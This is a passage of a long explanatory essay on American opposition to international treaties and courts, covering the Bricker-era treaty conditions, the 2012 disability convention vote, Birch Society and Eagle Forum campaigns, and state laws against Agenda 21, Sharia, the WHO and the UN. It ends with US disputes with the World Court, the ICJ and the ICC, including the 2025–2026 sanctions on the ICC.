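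In *U.S. Ratification of Human Rights Conventions*, the law professor Louis Henkin (1995) blamed this practice on "the ghost of Senator Bricker". He thought the Senate could declare a particular treaty not self-executing for a special reason, but he rejected a general power to do so. He pointed out that the covenant obliges each member to give victims an effective remedy. He also did not accept that such treaties would flood the courts, since most of the cases could already arise under the Constitution or civil rights laws. At least ten countries objected to American conditions on the covenant.

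According to Sloss, Americans agreed until the Second World War that every valid treaty overrode conflicting state law. He argues that in the 1950s Bricker's opponents invented an exception for treaties that were not self-executing, so that they could tell senators an amendment was unnecessary. He calls the result a "de facto Bricker Amendment". The Supreme Court applied the exception in *Medellín v. Texas*, which left Texas free to violate an obligation that the United States admitted having. Sloss considers this absurd, because the framers gave treaties supremacy to stop states from breaking them.

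Brownell's testimony supports part of this history, since he offered the Senate's power to attach conditions as an alternative to the amendment. But the idea that some treaties need legislation predated him. He cited an 1829 opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, and Bradley and Goldsmith list nineteenth-century trade treaties that would take effect only after Congress had acted. Sloss's argument depends on the narrower and more disputed claim that nobody had used the idea to shield state law.

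Bradley and Goldsmith also defend the conditions on their merits. About 15 per cent of American treaties since the founding have carried conditions that needed the other side's agreement, beginning with the Jay Treaty of 1794. Modern human rights treaties cover most of domestic life in vague language, and Bradley and Goldsmith think changes to domestic law on that scale should go through the House as well as the Senate. Like Rabkin, they reject the UN Human Rights Committee's claim that a clause can bind a state that declined to accept it.

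Their best argument is the political one that the United States joined none of the major human rights treaties until presidents and senators found conditions that both could accept. Without those conditions, the country would probably have stayed out, though Henkin's complaint that it promised little it was not already doing is fair.

Bricker still did not get everything he wanted. The Senate applies these declarations to only some treaties, *Missouri v. Holland* remains law, and his limits on executive agreements never became part of the Constitution.

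### The disability convention, 2012

Conditions of this kind did not win enough votes in the Senate for the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. George W. Bush's administration had helped negotiate the treaty, Barack Obama's had signed it in 2009, and much of it followed the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Supporters attached the usual conditions that the treaty would not be self-executing, disturb the powers of the states, or extend to private conduct beyond what American law already covered. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader of the Senate and a disabled veteran, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it.

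On 4 December 2012 the Senate voted 61–38 in favour, five votes short of two-thirds. All 38 opponents were Republicans, and eight Republicans voted yes. Home-schooling groups had led the campaign against the convention, warning that a clause about the best interests of the child would let the government, guided by a UN committee, overrule parents who taught disabled children at home.

Legally, the conditions met this objection. The committee could only make recommendations, and no parent or official could have enforced the convention in an American court. Opponents replied that judges and officials might use the committee's views anyway, and that the United States gained nothing by joining if its own law was already better. Many Republicans had also promised to oppose any treaty brought up in the short session after the November election, so some of the 38 votes against the convention may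 have had little to do with its content. But a second attempt in 2014, outside any such session, also failed, getting through committee but never reaching a vote of the full Senate.

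## Grassroots campaigns and state laws against the United Nations and foreign law

The home-schooling groups that fought the disability convention relied on methods activists had used since the late 1950s. While Bricker sought to amend the Constitution, a separate movement tried to persuade ordinary Americans that the United Nations was dangerous and that the country should leave it. Congress never agreed, but since 2010 several states have passed laws that take up the movement's themes.

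### "Get US Out!"

Robert Welch, a retired candy manufacturer, founded the John Birch Society in Indianapolis in 1958 to fight what he believed was extensive communist infiltration of American society, as HISTORY.com's *John Birch Society founded* (2010) recounts. He told the founding meeting that the communists planned to surrender American sovereignty "piece by piece and step by step" to international organisations, above all the UN. In January 1962 he launched a campaign for the United States to leave the UN, under the slogan "Get US Out!"

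*Blazing the Trail to Get US Out!* (Benoit, 2024) sets out the John Birch Society's case against the UN. It cites Alger Hiss, the State Department official who served as secretary-general of the UN's founding conference and later went to prison for perjury in a Soviet espionage case. It also cites Articles 25 and 43 of the UN Charter, which commit members to carry out the Security Council's decisions and to make armed forces available to it, and the Korean War, which the United States entered in 1950 with the Council's authorisation but without a vote of Congress. The Society also publicised *Freedom From War*, a disarmament plan that President Kennedy submitted to the UN in September 1961. In the plan's last stage, countries would keep only the forces they needed for internal order, and none could challenge a UN Peace Force.

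These documents were genuine, and Korea was a fair example of what Borah had feared in 1919. The rest of the case was weaker. The United States can veto any Security Council decision that isn't procedural. Article 43 takes effect only through special agreements with individual countries, and no country has ever made one. Kennedy's plan depended on a disarmament treaty with the Soviet Union, which the two sides never reached.

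Welch also differed from Bricker in blaming a conspiracy. He had suggested that Eisenhower was a communist agent. In February 1962 the conservative editor William F. Buckley denounced him for such claims in *National Review*. Welch wrote that the UN "should not be reformed, but abolished", so no reservation or amendment could have satisfied him.

The Society relied on its members to spread the message by handing out pamphlets, putting up billboards, showing films and collecting signatures for a petition to Congress. When the government ran out of copies of *Freedom From War*, the Society reprinted the plan and distributed it widely. A newspaper item from the early 1970s, *Birch Society Designates Day of Shame*, describes a four-day flyer campaign to turn the UN's anniversary, 24 October, into a day of protest.

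Benoit concedes that the campaign has not taken the country out of the UN but says it significantly delayed plans for world government. He offers no evidence that these plans would otherwise have advanced. His more modest claim, that the campaign helped move the idea of leaving from the fringe into ordinary politics, is easier to believe.

Phyllis Schlafly, an Illinois activist who led the successful fight against the Equal Rights Amendment, gave the cause a different emphasis. She founded Eagle Forum in 1972 and built it into a national lobbying network made up largely of conservative women. Eagle Forum opposed UN conventions on women's rights, children's rights, the law of the sea and disability. It warned mainly that the first two would let UN committees interfere with families, which worried many people who had no interest in Alger Hiss's role in founding the UN. Carter signed the women's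 convention in 1980, but the full Senate has never voted on it. No president has sent the Senate the children's convention, which the Clinton administration signed in 1995. Many other groups also opposed the two conventions, so it is hard to say how much Eagle Forum contributed to these outcomes.

The militia movement of the 1990s took the fear of the UN much further. Armed groups formed after deadly federal sieges at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, in 1992 and near Waco, Texas, in 1993. Some of their members believed that UN troops were preparing to occupy the country and that black helicopters were the advance guard. The John Birch Society supported the movement, according to EBSCO's entry on the group, and militias repeated the Society's demand to get the United States out of the UN and the UN out of the United States.

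### Agenda 21 and Alabama's law

Agenda 21 is a plan for sustainable development that governments adopted at a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, says in *Legislature's Latest* that President George H. W. Bush and the leaders of 177 other countries signed it. The plan is not a treaty and is not legally binding.

The UN's Agenda 21 came to look like a threat to property because it encouraged local governments to draw up their own sustainability plans, which often deal with land use. Hundreds of American cities and counties joined ICLEI, an international network of local governments that grew out of a 1990 meeting at the UN and promoted this kind of planning. A homeowner who disliked a new zoning rule or a limit on rural building could therefore trace it to a UN document through a consultant or an ICLEI membership fee. Opponents concluded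 that the UN was directing local planning. TheBlaze's *Alabama Takes a Stand Against Soros-Backed 'Agenda 21'* (2012) called the plan a "shadowy, backdoor attack on personal property rights". The Republican national platform rejected Agenda 21 the same year as a threat to American sovereignty.

The Alabama Legislature's *SB477* (2012) passed unanimously that spring, after only minutes of discussion in the House. One of its two main provisions forbids the state and its local governments to adopt policies traceable to Agenda 21 that restrict private property rights "without due process". The Fourteenth Amendment already forbade states to take property without due process, so this provision adds almost nothing. A town can still adopt any idea in Agenda 21 if it follows proper procedure.

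The second provision goes further by barring state and local governments from making agreements with, paying, or taking money from organisations that the UN has enlisted to help carry out Agenda 21. The law identifies these organisations only as those "defined in Agenda 21", which refers to non-governmental organisations in broad terms. ICLEI was the obvious target, but a literal reading could cover many charities and research groups.

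Newman (2012), in *Alabama Adopts First Official State Ban on UN Agenda 21*, reported that activists hoped other states would follow. The Southern Poverty Law Center dismissed the measure in *Fearing Global Dictatorship, Alabama Passes Pointless Law*. The law did almost nothing to protect property, but the wider campaign had effects. Around this time, a number of American cities and counties left ICLEI under pressure from residents, though no state law required them to.

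### Bans on foreign and international law

In November 2010, just over 70 per cent of Oklahoma voters approved State Question 755, which its sponsors called the Save Our State Amendment. It directed state courts not to look to "the legal precepts of other nations or cultures", and specifically not to consider international law or Sharia, the religious law of Islam. Its supporters took the objection to foreign courts a step further, fearing that American judges would apply foreign rules.

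Two days after the vote, Muneer Awad, director of the state chapter of a Muslim civil rights organisation, sued to stop the election board from certifying the result. Among other things, he argued that the amendment condemned his religion and would prevent a court from carrying out his will, which referred to Sharia. A federal judge blocked certification that month, and an appeals court upheld the order in January 2012.

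The Tenth Circuit decided *Awad v. Ziriax* (2012) under the First Amendment's ban on establishing a religion. A law that discriminates among religions survives only if the state can show a compelling interest and a close fit between the law and that interest. Oklahoma said its own constitutional amendment banned all religious law and mentioned Sharia only as an example. The judges pointed out that the amendment let Oklahoma courts apply another state's law unless that law included Sharia, and made no such exception for any other religion's rules. To show a compelling interest, Oklahoma offered one sentence about its concern with what law its courts apply. Its lawyers admitted that they knew of no case in which an Oklahoma court had used Sharia or the legal precepts of other nations.

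Late in the appeal, the state suggested that the court could strike out only the references to Sharia. The Tenth Circuit declined to consider this because the state had barely argued it. In August 2013 the trial judge ruled that the unconstitutional part could not be separated from the rest and struck down the whole amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Awad v. Ziriax*. The courts therefore never decided whether a state may forbid its judges to consider international law.

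A complete ban would have conflicted with Article VI of the Constitution, which binds state judges to apply valid treaties. State Question 755 listed the laws Oklahoma's judges should follow, including federal statutes and regulations, but left out treaties, and the explanation printed on the ballot said that international law included them. A court might have resolved this conflict by noting that the amendment also told judges to uphold the US Constitution, including Article VI. In *Court Upholds Ruling Blocking Oklahoma Sharia and International Law Ban*, the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Awad, warned that such bans would hamper cases about global business and international marriage and adoption. Outside the Beltway's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks Implementation Of Oklahoma Sharia Law Ban* added that an Oklahoma company might be unable to enforce a contract if the parties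 had agreed that Canadian law would govern it.

Most later laws avoided these problems by following a model bill called American Laws for American Courts, which Tennessee and Louisiana had adopted in 2010. The bill names no religion and tells courts to refuse a foreign law or judgment if applying it would deny someone a right that the state or federal constitution guarantees. Kansas passed a law of this kind in 2012 and Oklahoma in 2013, and Alabama's voters put similar language in their constitution in 2014. These laws are easier to defend in court, but they do much less, because American judges could already refuse to enforce foreign rules that offended basic public policy.

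Arizona's legislature used the older approach again in 2026, passing a bill that named Sharia along with other foreign legal systems that conflict with constitutional rights. Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it, and Arizona Senate Republicans criticized the veto in *Hobbs Vetoes National Security Package*.

### Laws against the WHO, the UN and the World Economic Forum

The COVID-19 pandemic made the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, a new target for the movement. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Florida was the first state to act, with a 2023 law on *International health organization policies* that bars public bodies and schools from adopting, on their own authority, such organisations' health guidelines.

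Louisiana went much further in May 2024. The Louisiana Legislature's *Jurisdiction of certain international organizations* (2024) declares that the WHO, the UN and the World Economic Forum "shall have no jurisdiction or power within the state". It also bars the state and its local governments from enforcing or implementing any rule, fee, tax, policy or mandate from these organizations.

Oklahoma followed within days, after a 74–19 House vote, according to The Washington Stand's *2 States Pass Bills Saying WHO Has 'No Authority'* (2024). Tennessee and Montana passed similar laws in May 2025. Montana's law also bars the state from collaborating on such mandates or spending public money on them, according to BillTrack50's *HB350*. Idaho's text is milder and names only the WHO. Under the Idaho Legislature's *World Health Organization Mandates*, nobody can compel the state to help enforce the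 WHO's requirements, and officials may not use those requirements to impose masks or vaccines contrary to state law.

Other legislatures have considered nearly identical bills, some with longer lists. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2775*, from 2026, added the International Criminal Court, the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and NATO. According to the staff summary, Arizona law already relies on international standards for measuring vehicle noise and training teachers about dyslexia. Those standards don't come from any body on the bill's list, but they illustrate how often states borrow rules from abroad because they are useful.

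In Kansas, members of the parents' group Moms for Liberty and private citizens told legislators considering House Bill 2204 that they were worried about pandemic treaties and individual liberty. Nobody testified against the bill, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Note on House Bill No. 2204* (2026). The House passed the bill 85 to 35 in January 2026, but it died in a Senate committee that April.

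### What the laws can do

Most of what these laws forbid could not happen anyway. The World Economic Forum, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council cannot tax Louisiana residents or give orders to a Louisiana sheriff. The Forum is a Swiss foundation best known for its annual conference in Davos, and it has no power to make law. The General Assembly can only recommend policies to member states. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the federal government carries them out under American law.

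A state also cannot override a self-executing treaty or a federal law that implements a treaty, which is why Missouri lost its challenge to the migratory bird law. If Congress passed a law to implement a UN agreement, federal officers could enforce it in Louisiana despite the state's statute, and Louisiana's judges would have to apply the federal law.

States can withhold their own help, however. The Supreme Court ruled in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not order state officers to run a federal programme. The Tenth Amendment Center (2024), which encourages states to resist federal power, describes Louisiana's law as a ban on state and local cooperation. This is a better legal theory than nullification, which The New American invoked in its headline *Louisiana Governor Signs Bill Nullifying UN, WHO, WEF*. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a treaty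 could require state officers to do what an ordinary statute cannot.

The laws have more force against treaties like the one in *Medellín*, which have no effect in American courts until Congress acts. They can also stop voluntary cooperation. A Louisiana health department that adopted a WHO guideline because its doctors thought it was sound might be breaking state law.

Much of the evidence suggests that these measures are symbolic. Oklahoma could not name a case that its foreign-law ban would have changed, and Alabama's House spent only minutes on Agenda 21. Kansas's cities and counties expected no cost from House Bill 2204. The Kansas attorney general's office warned of a possible "legal conflict with the federal government", but only if Washington required states to follow a policy it had coordinated with one of the three organisations.

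The other view is that the laws make any later agreement politically harder. They put legislators on record, give activists a victory to repeat elsewhere, and would give a state attorney general a statute to defend in court. Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Montana and Idaho together elect ten of the 34 senators needed to block a treaty. But these states are conservative, and their senators would probably be sceptical of a UN treaty anyway, so the laws are better evidence that opposition already exists than that they create it. The departures from ICLEI and the defeat of the disability convention suggest that organised constituents matter more than the statutes.

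Louisiana's law and the Kansas and Arizona bills do not mention artificial intelligence, but Louisiana's ban covers UN policies "of any kind", which would include rules on AI. A state university there could not voluntarily follow UN limits on its computing clusters, although a federal law imposing the same limits would still bind it. Louisiana's law would not cover an agreement run by a new agency outside the UN, but that would offer little protection because the legislature could add the agency to the law's list in a single session.

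## The International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court

Oklahoma's lawyers could not name a case in which a state court had applied foreign law, but the objection to foreign courts rests on real cases. International courts have ruled against the United States, ordered it to delay executions and authorised an investigation of American soldiers. Most of these cases come from two courts in The Hague. The International Court of Justice, part of the United Nations, settles disputes between states. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression.

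### The World Court vote of 1935

In the early 1920s the League of Nations set up the Permanent Court of International Justice, which Americans called the World Court. A country could join it without joining the League. The court could hear a dispute only if both governments had agreed, so membership did not oblige a country to answer a lawsuit. Presidents Harding, Coolidge, Hoover and Franklin Roosevelt all wanted the United States to join.

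The Senate approved membership in the Court in January 1926 by 76 votes to 17, but with conditions. The most troublesome concerned advisory opinions, legal views that the League's Council or Assembly could request. Senators worried that the League would ask the Court about American immigration law or the Monroe Doctrine. They therefore insisted that the Court give no opinion without American consent on any question in which the United States claimed an interest. Other members saw this as a veto and would not grant it outright. In 1929 Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, helped draft a compromise that let the United States object to a request and leave the Court if the League went ahead.

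By January 1935 Democrats held more than two-thirds of the Senate, and Roosevelt expected it to approve the treaty to join the World Court. Borah and Hiram Johnson of California, who had both opposed joining the League of Nations on any terms in 1919, led the opposition. Charles Coughlin, a priest with a huge radio audience, and William Randolph Hearst's newspapers urged the public to help defeat the treaty, and tens of thousands of telegrams reached the Senate in the last days. On 29 January the Senate voted 52–36 in favour, seven votes short of two-thirds, with twenty Democrats voting against.

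The sovereignty objection was weaker here than it had been against Article X, since nobody could have sued the United States without its consent. Opponents mostly argued that joining the Court would draw the country into the League. They also had a good example of judges deciding a political question. In 1931 the Court had advised, by eight votes to seven, that Austria could not lawfully form a customs union with Germany. Root's compromise dealt with advisory opinions, but it won over few of the senators who distrusted the League. In 1920, by contrast, most senators with sovereignty objections had voted for the treaty once it included their reservations.

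### The Connally reservation

The International Court of Justice replaced the World Court in 1945. Every UN member belongs to it automatically, but it can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. Two governments can agree to send it a particular dispute, or they can join a treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. A government can also declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration. Lawyers call this last arrangement compulsory jurisdiction, although no state has to accept it.

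When the Senate considered such a declaration in the summer of 1946, the Foreign Relations Committee's text excluded matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of the United States". The Court's Statute lets the judges settle disputes about their own jurisdiction, so they would have decided which matters were domestic. Tom Connally of Texas, the committee's Democratic chairman, proposed adding the words "as determined by the United States of America". He was thinking of immigration, tariffs and the Panama Canal. The Senate adopted his amendment by 51 votes to 12 and then approved the declaration by 60 to 2. Lodge's 1919 reservation on domestic questions had also left that decision to the United States.

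The drawback was reciprocity. A state accepts compulsory jurisdiction only towards states that accept the same obligation, so a defendant can use the limits in the other side's declaration as if they were its own. France had copied the American formula when it sued Norway in 1955 over bonds that French investors wanted repaid in gold. Norway's declaration had no such exception, but Norway invoked the one in France's and declared the matter domestic. In 1957 the Court dismissed the case by twelve votes to three.

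The United States had the same problem with Bulgaria, whose fighters shot down an Israeli airliner in 1955 and killed everyone on board, including several Americans. The United States sued in 1957. Bulgaria replied that it had determined the security of its airspace to be a domestic matter. American lawyers first argued that such a determination had to be reasonable. But if the judges could review Bulgaria's determination, they could also review an American one, and in 1960 the United States dropped the case.

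The British judge Hersch Lauterpacht thought declarations with such a reservation were void, because a government that can cancel a promise whenever it likes has not promised anything. The Court never ruled on the question. The Eisenhower administration supported removing the Connally reservation, but the Senate committee shelved the proposal in 1960. The reservation protected the United States from lawsuits about its domestic affairs but made American acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction nearly useless for suing other countries.

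### Nicaragua

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz told the UN that the American declaration would immediately stop covering disputes about Central America. Nicaragua sued three days later.

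In its 1946 declaration, the United States had promised six months' notice of termination, and the Court held it to that promise. The United States had a reasonable argument that Nicaragua had never properly accepted compulsory jurisdiction, because it had not completed the paperwork for its 1929 declaration. The United States did not invoke the Connally reservation, which would have required it to claim that mines in another country's harbours were an American domestic matter. In November 1984 the judges found by fifteen to one that they could hear the case, with only the American judge dissenting.

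The United States announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part in Nicaragua's case. In October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. In June 1986 the Court ruled against the United States on the main points by twelve to three. The judges rejected the argument that Washington was defending El Salvador against Nicaragua. They found that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and that it owed Nicaragua compensation. The United States vetoed Security Council resolutions calling on it to comply, and in 1991 a new, friendlier Nicaraguan government dropped the case without being paid.

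Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the withdrawal to senators mainly by arguing that the burden was unequal. Fewer than a third of UN members accepted compulsory jurisdiction, and the Soviet Union had never done so. Other states had sued the United States three times under its declaration, but it had never successfully used the declaration to sue another state. The complaint was fair, although the Connally reservation was partly to blame.

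The administration also argued that judges should not decide questions of collective security during an armed conflict. This resembled Mahan's worry in 1911 that honest arbitrators applying settled law would have to rule against American policy. The American case on self-defence was weak enough that impartial judges could easily have rejected it, though critics called the judges biased. The freedom-of-action objection explains the withdrawal better than distrust of foreigners does, since Washington had been happy with the same Court in 1980, when the judges ordered Iran to release the American embassy hostages.

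### Foreigners on death row

After the United States ended its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction, it was still party to many treaties that send disputes to the Court. One was an optional protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. The convention requires police to tell arrested foreigners without delay that they may contact their consulate. American police often did not know about this requirement. The federal government conducts foreign relations, but states run most criminal trials, so a county sheriff could put the United States in breach of the treaty.

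Paraguay sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1998 over Angel Breard, whom Virginia had sentenced to death. Germany sued in 1999 over Walter LaGrand, who faced execution in Arizona. In each case the Court ordered the United States to take all measures it could to delay the execution, but the state executed the man anyway. In 2001 the Court ruled that such orders are legally binding.

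Mexico then brought a much larger case, *Avena*, on behalf of 52 prisoners on death row. In March 2004 the Court found that American authorities had failed to tell 51 of them about their right to consular help. Mexico wanted the convictions annulled, but the Court required only that the United States "review and reconsider" the convictions and sentences, by means of its own choosing, to see whether the breach had harmed the defence. Oklahoma's governor commuted one prisoner's sentence that May, partly because of the ruling.

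George W. Bush, who had no record of leniency on executions as governor of Texas, decided to comply with the *Avena* judgment. In February 2005 he issued a memorandum saying that state courts would carry it out. A week later his administration withdrew from the optional protocol so that no country could bring another case of this kind.

Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, who had taken part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. Everyone accepted that *Avena* bound the United States under international law, but the Supreme Court had to decide whether Texas courts also had to apply it as domestic law. Each member of the UN "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice's decisions under the UN Charter, and Chief Justice Roberts read this as a promise that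 the political branches would act later. The Charter's only remedy for a breach is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, and he thought this remedy would make little sense if American judges had to enforce the ruling automatically.

Roberts also rejected Bush's memorandum, because Congress, not the president, is responsible for turning a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but urged Texas to hold the review anyway, since it would place little burden on the state. Texas executed Medellín that August. Congress never passed the bills introduced to carry out *Avena*.

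*Medellín* is reassuring to anyone worried about foreign judges, because neither the International Court nor a president acting alone could change the outcome of a state criminal case. But other governments concluded that the United States could lose a case and be unable to comply even if the federal government wanted to.

The first Trump administration further reduced the United States' ties to the Court. On 3 October 2018 the Court ordered the United States, under a 1955 friendship treaty, to lift some sanctions on Iran that affected humanitarian goods. The administration announced the same day that it would end the treaty. John Bolton, by then national security adviser, also announced that the United States would leave the optional protocol to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The Palestinians had just used that protocol to sue the United States over moving its embassy to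 Jerusalem.

The United States relied on both protocols in its hostage case against Iran, and because of these withdrawals it could not bring that case under them today. It had already protected itself from lawsuits under another treaty without withdrawing. It joined the Genocide Convention on the condition that each lawsuit against it under the treaty would need its consent, and in 1999 the Court dismissed Yugoslavia's genocide claim against it over NATO's bombing for that reason.

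### When the ICC can try Americans

The International Court of Justice cannot imprison anyone. The ICC can, and the United States has never joined it. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, gives it several routes to a defendant:

- It can try nationals of member states for crimes committed anywhere.
- It can try anyone, including nationals of non-members, for crimes committed on a member's territory.
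- A state that has not joined can accept its jurisdiction over crimes on that state's territory or by its nationals.
- The UN Security Council can refer a situation anywhere in the world, though the United States can veto such a referral.

The main American objection to the ICC is that it claims jurisdiction over citizens of non-member countries for acts committed in member countries. A US soldier accused of a war crime in Afghanistan, which joined in 2003, could face trial in The Hague even though neither the president nor the Senate ever accepted the treaty. Bellinger, who was the State Department's legal adviser in George W. Bush's second term, points out in *The ICC Has Real Flaws* that the court has no jurisdiction over American military action in Iran, which is not a member, or over border agents and police officers working inside the United States.

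Defenders of the rule say it is ordinary criminal law. Just Security's *The State Department's Campaign Against the ICC Rests on a Misunderstanding* compares it with the United States prosecuting foreigners for crimes on American soil. On this view, if Afghanistan may try an American for murder in Kabul, it can ask an international court to do so instead.

David Scheffer, who led the American delegation that negotiated over the court in 1998, argued that this let a treaty reach a country that had rejected it, against a basic principle of treaty law. The legal reply is that the Rome Statute places no duties on the American government and only exposes individuals to trial. That reply is incomplete, because soldiers usually act on government orders, so a soldier's trial can become a judgment on the policy. A local court in Kabul might also judge American policy in this way, but agreements usually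 keep American forces abroad out of local courts.

The ICC's members have treated consent as important for one crime, aggression. The rules they settled in 2010 exclude nationals of non-members from the court's jurisdiction over that crime unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States wants the same exclusion for every crime.

### Rome, the signature and the unsigning

Bill Clinton's administration supported the idea of a permanent criminal court and helped draft the treaty. It wanted the Security Council to control which cases went forward, or at least wanted the court to need a non-member's consent before trying that country's nationals for official acts. The conference rejected both proposals and adopted the Rome Statute on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States voted no, as did China and Israel.

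Clinton signed the treaty anyway on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature. He said that signing would let the United States influence how the court developed. But he also said that the treaty had significant flaws and that his successor should not send it to the Senate until they were fixed.

On 6 May 2002 the Bush administration unsigned the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, wrote to the UN secretary-general that the United States did "not intend to become a party" and therefore had no legal obligations from its signature. He later called this the happiest moment of his government service.

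The letter ended the United States' duty as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties prescribes no form or waiting period for this, so a letter is enough, and a president can send one without Senate approval. The UN still lists the United States as having signed in 2000, with the letter in a note, and a later president could seek to join.

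The letter mattered because the administration was about to press other countries not to hand Americans over to the court, and critics could have called that an attempt to defeat the treaty's purpose. Israel, Sudan and Russia later sent similar notices about the Rome Statute, and Donald Trump did the same with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019.

### Laws and agreements against the court

Congress passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act in August 2002, after the Senate backed it 75 to 19. It forbids federal, state and local authorities to cooperate with the ICC, and it originally cut off military aid to many member states. It also authorises the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans the court is holding, so opponents called it the Hague Invasion Act. An amendment by Senator Christopher Dodd, a Democrat, allows the United States to help international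 efforts to prosecute foreigners for atrocities.

Meanwhile, the administration asked governments to promise that they would not surrender Americans to the court. It relied on Article 98 of the Rome Statute, which stops the court from requesting a surrender that would break certain agreements between states. The European Union argued that the article covered only soldiers and officials whom one country had sent to another, not every American citizen. More than a hundred governments still signed, according to Bellinger.

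These agreements came close to giving Washington what it had failed to get in Rome, but countries that refused to sign them, including some that were helping the United States against al-Qaeda, lost aid. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, said this was like "shooting ourselves in the foot", and Bush waived many of the restrictions. Congress repealed the ban on military aid in 2008.

### Sanctions

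In March 2020 ICC judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that included alleged torture by American soldiers and CIA officers. In June Trump issued an order allowing sanctions, and in September his administration sanctioned the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda. Joe Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. Later that year Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, gave the American part of the investigation low priority and concentrated on the Taliban and Islamic State.

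The dispute revived in November 2024, when ICC judges issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over alleged crimes in Gaza. Israel is not a member either, but the ICC treats Palestine as one. In January 2025 the House passed a bill requiring sanctions, with 45 Democrats joining the Republicans. The bill failed in the Senate, where the 54–45 vote fell short of the 60 votes needed to proceed. Trump then imposed sanctions through Executive Order 14203 on 6 February 2025.

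The administration sanctioned Khan first, then a series of judges and prosecutors. In September 2025 it added Palestinian human rights groups, including Al-Haq, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Counter Narcotics and Counter Terrorism Designation Updates* (2025). The Asser Institute's *What US sanctions against the ICC mean for international justice* (2026) explains that the sanctions ban named people from entering the United States, freeze their property there, and forbid anyone under American jurisdiction to provide them with services.

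On 13 July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to take the International Criminal Court (ICC) apart "brick by brick". In a video quoted in The Irish Times' *Marco Rubio starts campaign to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026), he warned that Americans would be "at the mercy of foreign judges, thousands of miles away". The State Department called the ICC an "unaccountable global arbiter" and proposed urging members to leave, in an announcement reprinted in Human Rights Voices' *State Department Launches Campaign to Dismantle International Criminal Court's Threat* (2026). JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) noted that only the members can dissolve the court. Between June and August, Burkina Faso, Niger, Mali, Chad and Venezuela announced that they would withdraw, The American Conservative reported.

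The administration sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, in August, and on 9 October it sanctioned the ICC itself. By then the administration had sanctioned 17 people under the 2025 order, according to IANS's *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The new measures ban transactions with the court and block its property in the United States, but a licence lets essential operations continue for 180 days. Rubio threatened to "end the ICC" unless it stopped threatening Americans. Three of the court's judges were already suing to overturn the order and the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

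The full sanctions are due to take effect on 7 April 2027. The United States wants the ICC to try only nationals of its member states. Diplomats quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *ICC discusses planned US sanctions* thought the members would not agree, though one described a proposal to exempt soldiers on international missions. Some also saw room to clarify the rules for sitting heads of state. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had called in November for an end to the court's jurisdiction over such leaders.

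According to Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026), the court's 125 members responded to this pressure on 7 December 2026 by unanimously agreeing to set up a contact group of up to eleven states to seek an end to the sanctions. They adopted none of the American demands, and the group cannot make decisions for the other members. By then judges had closed the part of the Afghanistan investigation that could have examined American troops, which removed the most concrete threat to Americans, but the sanctions remained.

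### Due process and accountability

Opponents say that an American tried at the ICC would lose protections the Bill of Rights guarantees. ICC defendants have a lawyer, the presumption of innocence and the right to question witnesses, and judges must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But the court has no jury, and the prosecutor can appeal an acquittal, which American law normally forbids.

This argument is stronger against joining the court than against its power over Americans who commit crimes abroad. An American accused of murder in France already faces trial under French procedure, and the United States extradites its citizens to countries without American-style juries. But if the United States joined the ICC, it might have to surrender someone for a crime committed at home, where the Constitution guarantees a jury. Supporters of the court would need to answer that objection with more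 than the claim that its judges are fair.

The court's accountability is harder to settle. The prosecutor can open an investigation without a request from any government, although three judges must approve it. The member states elect the judges and the prosecutor and can remove them, but Americans have no vote because the United States is not a member. Just Security argues that judges and member states provide a real check. It also concedes that Khan did the court lasting damage in Washington. He reportedly suggested that he might delay or drop warrant requests if Israel gave him access, and then announced the requests on television. Allegations of sexual misconduct against him added to the damage.

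The main reply to both objections is that the ICC is a court of last resort. Under Article 17 of the Rome Statute, it must leave a case alone if a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it, or has genuinely investigated it and decided not to prosecute. The rule applies to non-members too, so the United States could keep its soldiers from being tried at the ICC by genuinely investigating them itself. Britain's experience supports this. In 2020 the prosecutor found a reasonable basis to believe that some British troops had committed war crimes in Iraq, but she closed her inquiry because she could not conclude that Britain had been unwilling to investigate or prosecute.

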